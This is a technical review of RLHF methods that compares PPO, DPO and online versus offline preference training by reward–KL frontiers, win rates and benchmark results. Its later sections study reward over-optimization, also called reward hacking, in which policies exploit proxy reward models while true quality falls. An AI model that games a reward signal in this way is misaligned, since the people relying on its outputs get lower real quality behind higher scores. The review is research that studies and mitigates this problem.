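Chang and colleagues did not report a reward for DPO, but their PPO policy won more comparisons than DPO at less than half the KL. They also measured ROUGE-2, the overlap in two-word sequences between the generated summaries and human-written ones. The SFT model scored 12.3, PPO 12.0 and DPO 7.9, about a third below SFT. This drop is separate evidence that the DPO policy had moved a long way from the SFT model, though low overlap doesn't make a summary bad.

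The rewards in the table come from the same kind of learned model that PPO trains on, which favors PPO on that measure. The GPT-4 win rates are a partial check, because neither method trained on them, and PPO leads by 9 to 14 percentage points. In the larger *REBEL* comparison, the two methods have the same reward but very different win rates, so either the reward model overrates DPO's summaries or GPT-4 underrates them.

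A more serious limitation is that each row compares one DPO setting with one PPO setting. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier checkpoint might have reached 27 nats with a respectable reward. With the same dataset and model size, DPO's KL was 37 nats in one paper and 64 in the other, yet the win rates were only about one point apart. The extra KL seems to have helped DPO very little, though the two papers used different SFT models. The table therefore shows that these DPO policies used their KL inefficiently, but it can't show that every DPO policy would.

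*REBEL* also includes a version of DPO that repeatedly samples new responses and labels them with the reward model. With 2.8 billion parameters, its reward was 2.37 and its KL was 28.1, almost the same as PPO's, and the match was just as close with 1.4 billion. Its win rates were still about 4 points lower than PPO's. The near match in reward and KL suggests that DPO's high KL came more from the fixed dataset than from the form of its loss.

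### Higher reward at higher KL

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) plots true frontiers for summarization and dialogue. Its method, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy according to the difference in their rewards, without a value model. The plots use an online variant of DPO instead of the original offline method. This variant trains on fresh pairs of responses and samples their preference labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by the reward model's scores. The labels therefore reflect the size of the reward gap, unlike those in the 2023 sentiment data.

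For summarization, Wu and colleagues started from a model with 6 billion parameters and evaluated it on 200 test posts every 500 gradient steps, using the reward model's score to measure reward. Online DPO learned faster than PPO and could reach higher rewards, but it used KL less efficiently. At the same reward, its KL was 25% higher than P3O's. The order of DPO and PPO on KL efficiency is the reverse of the 2023 result, but this experiment used a different version of DPO and a proxy reward instead of a gold one.

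Wu and colleagues hypothesized a reason for the inefficiency but did not test it separately. DPO moves the policy toward its target by reducing a classification loss, which does not guarantee a good tradeoff between reward and KL along the way, whereas each PPO update is meant to improve the penalized reward.

For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset and plotted PPO and online DPO against different versions of P3O, so the frontiers don't compare PPO and DPO directly. However, they also reported results for the checkpoint of each method with the highest reward:

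| Policy | Reward | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −1.195 | 0 | 0 | 113 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 0.06 | 109 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 0.14 | 89 |

Neither method dominates here. Online DPO earned 0.315 more reward, but its KL divergence was 5 nats higher, so it scores higher than PPO on the penalized objective only if $\beta$ is below about 0.063. Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.2 in their tests of P3O, so reasonable choices fall on both sides of that threshold.

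Online DPO reached a much higher reward than PPO, but it also had a higher KL from the SFT model. Compared with the SFT model, PPO gained 0.083 of reward per nat and online DPO gained 0.075. Reward per nat normally falls as KL increases, so the two policies could lie on the same frontier.

Online DPO and PPO also performed similarly when GPT-4 compared each with P3O. Online DPO won 45.4% of its comparisons with P3O, and P3O won 57.0% of its comparisons with PPO.

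### Win rates without KL

Ji and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences for summaries and for the helpfulness part of the HH dialogues. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the SFT model and with the responses human labelers had preferred in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries: wins against SFT | Summaries: wins against preferred response | Dialogue: wins against SFT | Dialogue: wins against preferred response |
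|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| DPO on reward-model scores | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |

PPO's 20-point lead over ordinary DPO on summaries is too large to be sampling error. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts per comparison, so the difference between two win rates is uncertain by about 13 points either way. With that margin, the experiment can't show whether PPO is better or worse than the version of DPO trained on reward-model scores. On dialogue, that version won more often than PPO against the SFT model and slightly less often against the preferred responses.

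These results are hard to place on a reward–KL frontier, because Ji and colleagues did not report KL in the win-rate tables and the methods had different KL coefficients. Pairwise DPO used $\beta = 0.5$, as Rafailov and colleagues had for summaries. The default for PPO was 0.1, and the two coefficients in score-based DPO multiply to 0.05. Pairwise DPO may have won less often partly because its larger coefficient kept it closer to the SFT model. The *REBEL* results make this less likely as a general explanation, since DPO there moved at least as far from the SFT model as PPO did and still won less often.

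DPO's 10-point lead on news articles in the original paper didn't replicate either. Chang and colleagues ran a similar test with policies trained on Reddit posts and found win rates of 6.0% for DPO and 8.5% for PPO. The 2.5-point difference is small, so this is better evidence against a robust DPO lead than for a PPO lead.

Model size could explain some of the disagreement, since the 2023 sentiment experiment used a model with only 774 million parameters. On HH dialogue, Chang and colleagues found that PPO improved more than DPO when model size increased from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. On summaries, however, PPO's lead in *REBEL* shows no clear trend with size. It was 9 points at 1.4 billion parameters, 14 at 2.8 billion and 9 at 6.9 billion. For the 6.9-billion comparison, *REBEL* took PPO's win rate from Huang and colleagues instead of training a new policy.

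### How researchers tuned the baselines

Each of these papers introduced a new method and compared it with both PPO and DPO, except the offset paper, which had no PPO runs. The researchers had a reason to make their own method look good, but no obvious reason to favor PPO over DPO. However, the amount of tuning differed, and PPO usually got more.

Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO, chose the one with the best frontier, and reused it for online DPO without further tuning. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that every method saw the same number of responses. Ji and colleagues ran 15 trials to find good PPO settings for the sentiment task, and 10 for the human preference datasets. They trained only the value model for the first few steps, which helped PPO converge. DPO used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as EXO.

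Chang and colleagues could reuse good PPO settings for their new method, DR-PO, because it uses PPO's update rule and works with the same hyperparameters. DPO had no such connection to DR-PO.

This extra work on PPO may be necessary for a fair comparison, since PPO is more sensitive to its settings. But it means the later papers compare carefully tuned PPO with roughly standard DPO. A developer with little time for tuning might see a smaller lead for PPO, or even find DPO ahead, as in the 2023 results.

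Win rates against human-written summaries suggest that PPO was much stronger in *REBEL* than in the original DPO paper, while DPO was at least as strong. In the original 2023 paper, a 6-billion-parameter model won about 61% of comparisons with DPO and 57% with PPO. In *REBEL*, a 6.9-billion-parameter model won 68% with DPO and 78% with PPO. The models and evaluations differ, so only the rough pattern is informative.

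### What better PPO training changed

Xu and colleagues studied PPO itself instead of using it as a baseline. They tested its components one at a time and identified three changes that mattered most:

- **Advantage normalization.** The advantage is the gap between the outcome of a response and the value model's forecast. Rescaling these gaps within each batch keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the rewards varies.
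- **Large batches.** Averaging over more responses reduces the noise in each update.
- **A moving reference model.** After an update, the reference's parameters shift slightly toward the policy's: $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$, with $\alpha$ just below 1.

With these changes, PPO did better than DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model scored 22.4%, against 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters.

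The first two changes make PPO better at optimizing the same objective, so they should bring its frontier closer to the ideal one. The moving reference, however, changes the objective. The KL penalty then measures distance from a model that follows the policy, so the policy can gradually move far from the original SFT model without incurring the full penalty. A higher benchmark score from this change could reflect a better tradeoff or simply a larger KL. To tell which, an experimenter would have to plot reward against KL from the original SFT model. Xu and colleagues' main results are benchmark scores, so they show that PPO can produce better models than DPO but not that it has the higher frontier.

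These changes also do not fully explain the 2023 sentiment result, because Rafailov and colleagues' PPO implementation already used normalized rewards and large batches.

Another weakness in PPO may have remained. Wu and colleagues proved that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt can change PPO's updates, although the optimal policy stays the same. The value model's forecasts for that prompt are wrong until it learns the new constant. Two reward models that agree on every preference can therefore lead PPO to different policies. Normalizing advantages across a batch removes a shift that all prompts share, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. DPO and P3O avoid the problem because the constant cancels.

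*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison and colleagues, compared the two methods on the same preference data without promoting a third method. PPO outperformed DPO by at most 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. These results are also benchmark scores rather than a reward–KL frontier, but they suggest that the wide gaps on TL;DR summaries don't carry over to every task.

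## At equal KL, does training on fresh samples beat training on a fixed dataset?

Training on fresh samples usually does better, according to the most direct test. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the training responses. A comparison of PPO and DPO changes both, so it can't separate their effects. At the same KL from the SFT model, the policy trained on its own fresh samples generally had a higher win rate than the policy trained on stored responses.

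### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, used the loss from identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ again standing for the log-ratios of the preferred response and the other one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Unlike DPO, IPO has a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap between the log-ratios and penalizes any overshoot. In the two-outcome example with $\beta = 0.5$ and labelers who always choose a success over a failure, IPO stops at a gap of 1, which gives a success rate of 0.73 and a KL of 0.11 nats. This holds whether the pairs come from the reference or from the current policy, so with perfect optimization, online and offline training would produce the same policy. If the two policies differ in practice,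 the cause must be something the example leaves out, such as limited data or imperfect optimization.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human-labeled pairs. Its judgments serve as the gold standard.
2. Relabel all the pairs with the gold model.
3. For the offline method, train a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabeled pairs.
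4. For the online method, train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabeled pairs. The policy then writes two responses to each prompt, the proxy picks the winner, and the policy takes a step on the IPO loss.

A preference model takes both responses as input and predicts which one is preferred, whereas a reward model scores each response separately. The online and offline methods start from the same judgments, and the online method adds no new ones from the gold model.

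Tang and colleagues ran this comparison on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, a collection of users' choices between two chatbots' answers. They fine-tuned the starting policy on the preferred and rejected responses from all four, so that it could write similar responses before preference training began.

To measure KL, they sampled one response to each of 256 prompts, computed the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every token, and summed over the response. The vertical axis of their plots is win rate instead of reward. The gold model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the gold model. All the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't test how either method generalizes to new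 prompts.

### Online training did better at the same KL

On all four datasets, the online method generally had a higher win rate at a given KL, and its peak win rate was also higher. The gap between peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Both methods eventually over-optimized, and their win rates fell as KL kept rising, so stopping the offline runs too early does not fully explain the online method's lead.

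The two methods didn't get equal tuning. The offline results pool runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online results come from a single setting. The extra runs favored the offline method, but it still did worse. The online setting, however, came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization task.

The online method had an advantage of its own, since it used an extra trained model and far more computation to generate and label responses. Tang and colleagues deliberately compared the methods at equal KL, not equal computation. Their plots show how much a policy improves per nat of KL, so a developer with a fixed number of GPU hours might still prefer the offline method.

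### Which training responses help?

An online policy trains on many more kinds of response than the fixed dataset contains, and this alone could explain its lead. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. They then trained a policy on the same pairs and labels in random order.

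Shuffling the data removed most of the online advantage. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled data produced little improvement over ordinary offline training. Wider coverage and the proxy's labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled dataset had both. However, its pairs were no longer matched to the policy at each point in training. A pair from late in the online run compares two responses that the starting policy would rarely write, so it provides little information about how to improve that policy.

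Tang and colleagues also built offline datasets from policies at different stages of online training, and had the gold model label them:

| Source of the two responses | Labels | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, similar to samples from the SFT policy | Gold | Worse than online training |
| All pairs from an online run, shuffled | Proxy | Little better than the original pairs, except on Chat Arena |
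| Final online policy (4,000 steps) for both | Gold | Slightly better than the SFT policy, with low win rates throughout |
| Online policies at 800 and 4,000 steps | Gold | No better than the original pairs |
| SFT policy and online policy at 800 steps | Gold | About as good as the original pairs, depending on the dataset |

In the third row, a policy trained on responses from the final online policy barely improved, even though those responses were much better than the ones in the original pairs and were labeled by the gold model. This is surprising if one thinks of offline training as imitating good responses. Widening the quality gap between the two responses didn't help either. The datasets that worked best had at least one response from near the starting policy.

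This may help explain why DPO did so well in the 2023 sentiment experiment. Rafailov and colleagues sampled all of the preference pairs from the reference model, which by this evidence is about the best source for an offline method. The pairs in the TL;DR summarization dataset came from other models, and later researchers found that DPO did worse than PPO on that dataset. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the source of the pairs is only a plausible contributing cause.

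### Ranking responses and writing them

Offline training makes the policy a classifier of stored pairs, so poor classification is another possible cause of the gap. Tang and colleagues found that the offline policies classified less accurately than a proxy preference model of the same size. The proxy model ranked 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the policies, judged by their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%.

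But among the offline policies, accuracy on the stored pairs had little correlation with win rate. The online policies ranked slightly fewer than half of these pairs correctly, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies. A low classification loss on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved.

None of the policies ranked pairs of its own samples better than chance. If the gold preferences follow a consistent ordering, the optimal policy for IPO would rank these pairs correctly. Tang and colleagues concluded that all their policies, including the online ones, were probably far from optimal. Their online curve is higher than the offline one, but neither should be treated as the ideal frontier.

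### The Chat Arena exception

On Chat Arena, offline training on the shuffled online data nearly matched online training, so which responses the data contained mattered more than their order.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO, a contrastive loss that, like DPO, depends on the gap between two responses, with a "best-of-two" loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which fine-tunes the policy on only the winner of each pair. The online method still had the better curve on every dataset in this test except Chat Arena, where the offline method matched it and was slightly ahead at high KL. Tang and colleagues suggested that imitating the winning responses may be enough for this dataset. That would make sense if the stored winners were much better than what a small policy could write, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

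Shuffling also did much less harm with the best-of-two loss. Offline training on the shuffled data matched online training over the KL range these runs covered. So the order of the data seems to matter mainly for contrastive losses, and for plain imitation the selection of responses explains most of the difference.

Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training slowly. Tang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the proxy model the same size. They divided each offline method's best win rate by the best online win rate at the same policy size. On two of three datasets, training on shuffled online data caught up substantially as the policy grew, while training on ordinary offline data gained much less. With 3 billion parameters, online and offline training performed about equally on Chat Arena. These results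 don't rule out the gap closing in much larger models, but they give no sign that it will close soon with ordinary preference data.

### What carries over to DPO and PPO

Tang and colleagues ran neither DPO nor PPO, so the result needs an argument before it applies to them.

For offline DPO, the argument is fairly strong. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already compared six offline losses on the summarization task, including DPO and IPO. Each loss applies a different function $f$ to the same quantity, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$. They trained policies with fewer than a billion parameters over a wide range of $\beta$, saved checkpoints every 2,000 steps, and plotted win rate against KL, again with an 11-billion-parameter gold model as the judge.

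The six curves looked much alike, with peaks at similar win rates and KL, but the best $\beta$ differed. IPO and another squared loss did best with $\beta$ near 1, while most of the others, including DPO, did best with $\beta$ nearer 10. Comparing the losses at equal $\beta$ would therefore have made them look more different than they are. If offline IPO and offline DPO have nearly the same frontier, replacing one with the other should not remove a clear online lead.

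*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) directly compares reward–KL curves for DPO with and without further rounds of online data. The online rounds improved the frontier, even though offline DPO used more offline data than the first online round did. The *REBEL* results on summaries fit this pattern, since repeated sampling lowered DPO's KL to about PPO's level.

The connection to PPO comes from the mathematics of the online loss. Expanding the square in the IPO loss gives

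$$(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \text{constant}.$$

*Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that when both responses are fresh samples from the policy, the gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. The other term raises the probability of responses that tend to win against the policy's other samples. Together, the average gradient is

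$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{IPO}}\big] = -\frac{4}{\beta}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( W(\pi_\theta) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{IPO}}$ is the loss on one pair and $W$ is the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The expression in the large parentheses has the same form as PPO's objective, with a win rate in place of the reward. When the pairs come from a fixed dataset, the squared term instead penalizes large log-ratios on the stored responses, and this equality no longer holds. Online and offline IPO therefore share a formula, but only the online version directly penalizes the KL on the horizontal axis of the plot.

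This makes it reasonable to expect that well-optimized PPO would also have a better frontier than an offline method. But a particular PPO run may not, because poor optimization can cancel the advantage of fresh samples, as it probably did in the 2023 runs with the gold reward.

### Why fresh samples help without new human judgments

The online lead is puzzling because sampling new responses and labeling them with the proxy model can't add information about what people prefer. The proxy's preference training comes only from the stored pairs, and its labels add no human judgments.

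Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum if reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions and optimization is exact. This holds for any number of preference pairs and any coverage. Any practical difference must come from how hard that optimum is to find or how networks generalize from limited data.

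They then ran DPO online and offline on TL;DR summaries, with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Both versions had the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of gradient steps.

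Online DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO across three random seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its lead stayed between 10 and 12 percentage points in a test that varied the amount of preference data. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gap, because Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and got much better results from it than earlier papers had. A round of online DPO with no additional human data also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

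Their "online" data was only partly fresh, since they sampled it once before training and didn't update it as the policy changed. They didn't plot a frontier, but they did estimate KL from the policy's own samples, as part of a score that combines fit to the preference data with a KL penalty. The extra online round improved that score. This is evidence that the gain didn't come only from a larger KL, though it doesn't show the two methods' win rates at equal KL.

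Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model needs to learn only what makes a summary good, and can learn it from fewer examples. Optimizing a policy against that model then limits the search to policies that are good by a fairly simple standard. Offline DPO has to learn how to write a good summary directly from the preference pairs, which is a harder problem even if both networks are the same size.

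Several of their results support this account:

- **The judge can be small.** A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better.
- **Reward models generalized better.** They predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, as Huang and colleagues had also found.
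- **More prompts added little.** Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts and reward-model labels barely changed the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the sheer number of samples.

The account also predicts that the online lead vanishes when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and an extra round of online DPO added at most about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it, so writing is no harder than judging. With these labels, the extra round added nothing.

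Both predictions came true, which is consistent with the account, but the same results would also follow from other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. A reward model without access to the human-written summary will also produce poor labels, and no method benefits from fresh samples with poor labels.

The account is probably incomplete. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, the offline policy trained on the preference model's labels for all the online responses and still did worse than the online policy on most datasets. A good preference model seems to help most when it labels responses that the policy is currently likely to write. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, proving that each batch of on-policy DPO can improve the coverage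 of the next if the new samples get preference labels.

### How fresh do the samples have to be?

Slightly outdated samples seem to work as well as fresh ones. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data slightly, keeping each pair near its original place in the sequence, the policy performed as well as it did without shuffling. Performance dropped with heavier shuffling.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the same idea at a larger scale, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model generated responses while another trained on them with DPO. The generating copy received the trained weights after every step in the online version, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the "semi-online" versions, and never in the offline version. The researchers also ran GRPO, an online algorithm based on PPO that replaces the value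 model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

They trained separate models on math problems, where software checked the final answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 test and length-corrected win rates, judged by GPT-4o, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
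|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | Not reported | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

Semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. In mathematics, the differences among the online and semi-online results are within the statistical error. Semi-online training is also easier to organize, because many machines can generate responses in parallel between updates. A delay of 100 steps worked for mathematics but made training on user requests unstable, so the safe delay depends on the task and the settings.

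This experiment separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of having a judge more cleanly than Swamy and colleagues' does. Both the online and offline versions used the answer checker or the reward model to label pairs. The offline version's responses came from the starting policy, the best source in Tang and colleagues' tests, but it still scored more than 20 points lower on AlpacaEval than the online version. A good judge and samples from the starting policy were not enough to match online training once the policy had changed during training.

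Online DPO and GRPO perform similarly, which suggests that the choice of loss matters less than the source of the responses. GRPO is much closer to PPO than to offline DPO. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise places online preference methods between offline methods and reinforcement learning, and notes that they are still limited by what the policy itself produces.

However, Lanchantin and colleagues did not report realized KL, so their results can't show which method is better at equal KL. In the mathematics runs, the online and semi-online versions of DPO also updated the reference model during training, while the offline version kept it fixed. Updating the reference loosens the KL penalty, as it did in Xu and colleagues' work. In the runs on user requests, all the DPO versions used the same fixed reference and $\beta = 0.01$, which makes that comparison fairer.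 But the online policies' responses grew longer during training, so some of the 20-point lead could come from a larger KL.

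## What happens to quality as each method moves further from the reference?

Under both PPO and DPO, quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from the reference. In controlled experiments, the training objective keeps improving even as gold reward falls. DPO can pass its peak quality before it has trained on half of its data. The result of a comparison between the two methods therefore depends on which part of each method's quality curve the experimenters measured.

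### Why a measured curve can fall when the ideal frontier can't

On the ideal frontier for a reward function, reward never falls as the KL limit rises, because a policy can stay below the limit. But training maximizes a proxy (a reward model for PPO, the implicit reward for DPO), and a policy that is optimal for the proxy can score poorly on the gold reward.

Suppose the reference gives plain bad responses 50% of the time, good ones 49% of the time, and flashy bad ones 1% of the time. The gold reward is 1 for good responses and 0 for the rest. The reward model scores the plain and good responses correctly, but it has seen few flashy ones and gives them a 2. The table shows the policies that maximize the penalized proxy reward exactly:

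| Beta | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.47 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 4.58 |

A policy trained on the gold reward would reach 1.00 at 0.71 nats. The proxy-trained policy never gets above 0.78, and by 2 nats it is worse than the reference. Better optimization wouldn't help, since every policy in the table is already optimal for its $\beta$.

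### The rise and fall under PPO

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect systematically at OpenAI. In place of human labelers, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then used PPO to optimize a policy against a proxy, usually with no KL penalty, and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model as the policy moved away from its starting point.

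The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This formula fitted the gold curve well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ come from fitting the curve, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A policy therefore loses the whole gain once its KL reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak.

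The formula's slope is infinite at the reference, so it is probably a poor guide to the low-KL end of a frontier. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this flaw, but those extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

The fall in gold reward requires errors that get worse as the policy leaves the reward model's training data, and Gao and colleagues expected such errors to be mainly responsible. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even where it no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold reward, but by less than the proxy score rises.

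Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger KL. More preference data also helped. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but four passes over the same data did no better than one. Policy size had little effect on the location of the peak, which came at almost the same KL with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

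### Does a KL penalty raise the curve or only choose the stopping point?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of several strengths. In this experiment, a stronger penalty worked like early stopping, making the policy settle at a smaller KL without measurably improving the gold reward at any given KL.

The KL penalty raised the *proxy* reward at a given KL, so a frontier plotted with the reward model that PPO trained on can improve without any gain in real quality. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping slows the policy's drift even without a KL penalty.

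*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with open models, in which 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, over-optimization disappeared only at a KL penalty weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward. When policies were trained on a cautious combination of five reward models, such as the lowest of the five scores, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. Improving the proxy was therefore more useful than strengthening the penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reproduces the rise and fall in gold reward under standard PPO, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

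More recent evidence suggests that the form of the penalty can change the gold curve. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR summaries with GRPO and reset the reference to the current policy at regular intervals. When they plotted gold reward against KL from the *original* policy, resetting did better than any fixed penalty weight.

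With perfect optimization, resetting would have no such advantage. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds give $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{i r/\beta}$ (after normalization), which is the optimum for a fixed penalty of $\beta/i$. Ackermann and colleagues think resetting helps because, with enough steps between resets, the policy settles where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate there.

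Ackermann and colleagues compared policies by KL from the original model, so a larger KL can't explain their result, though it might explain the gains from Xu and colleagues' moving reference. Resetting the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% with Pythia-1B, but made no real difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them).

Resets hardly helped DPO, changing its win rate by less than 2 points in all four models. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise found that periodic resets used KL less efficiently than adjusting $\beta$ for each preference pair.

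### The same hump under DPO

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Some of the evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). Rafailov and Finn co-wrote both this study and the 2023 DPO paper.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" compares DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR. SLiC's loss on each pair is $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l))$, so it stops widening the gap $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ once $\beta$ times the gap reaches 1. Each loss was run at each model size with seven values of $\beta$, for one epoch with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

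For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint usually peaked after about 25% of the epoch (about 23,000 pairs) and then got worse as KL kept growing. There were few checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. One caption in the appendix links the early decline to low KL budgets, but the main text and later work link it to high ones.

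In that later work, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two epochs with three random seeds. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. In the 2024 result, people chose the preferred summaries but GPT-4 judged the policies, so a policy could have lost points by matching human taste more closely. The 2025 experiment rules out that explanation because a gold reward model both labeled the pairs and judged the summaries.

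Nguyen and colleagues also tested a remedy that weights each pair by how much more or less probable its two responses have become under the current policy, with a limit on extreme weights. Pairs that the policy has moved away from count for less, so the updates shrink. With $\beta = 0.01$, the KL leveled off at about 30 nats, and the win rate didn't decline.

At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model in the 2024 study reached a much higher KL than the larger models and began to over-optimize almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size barely changed the KL at which quality peaked. A plausible reason for the difference is that PPO's reward model stays the same when the policy changes size, whereas a DPO policy is also its own reward model. A smaller DPO policy is therefore both a worse reward model and a worse text generator.

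At a given $\beta$, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC, and its largest model showed little or no over-optimization. This fits IPO's penalty for overshooting, but a lower KL at the same $\beta$ doesn't show that IPO has a better frontier. Tang and colleagues had found similar peaks for IPO and DPO.

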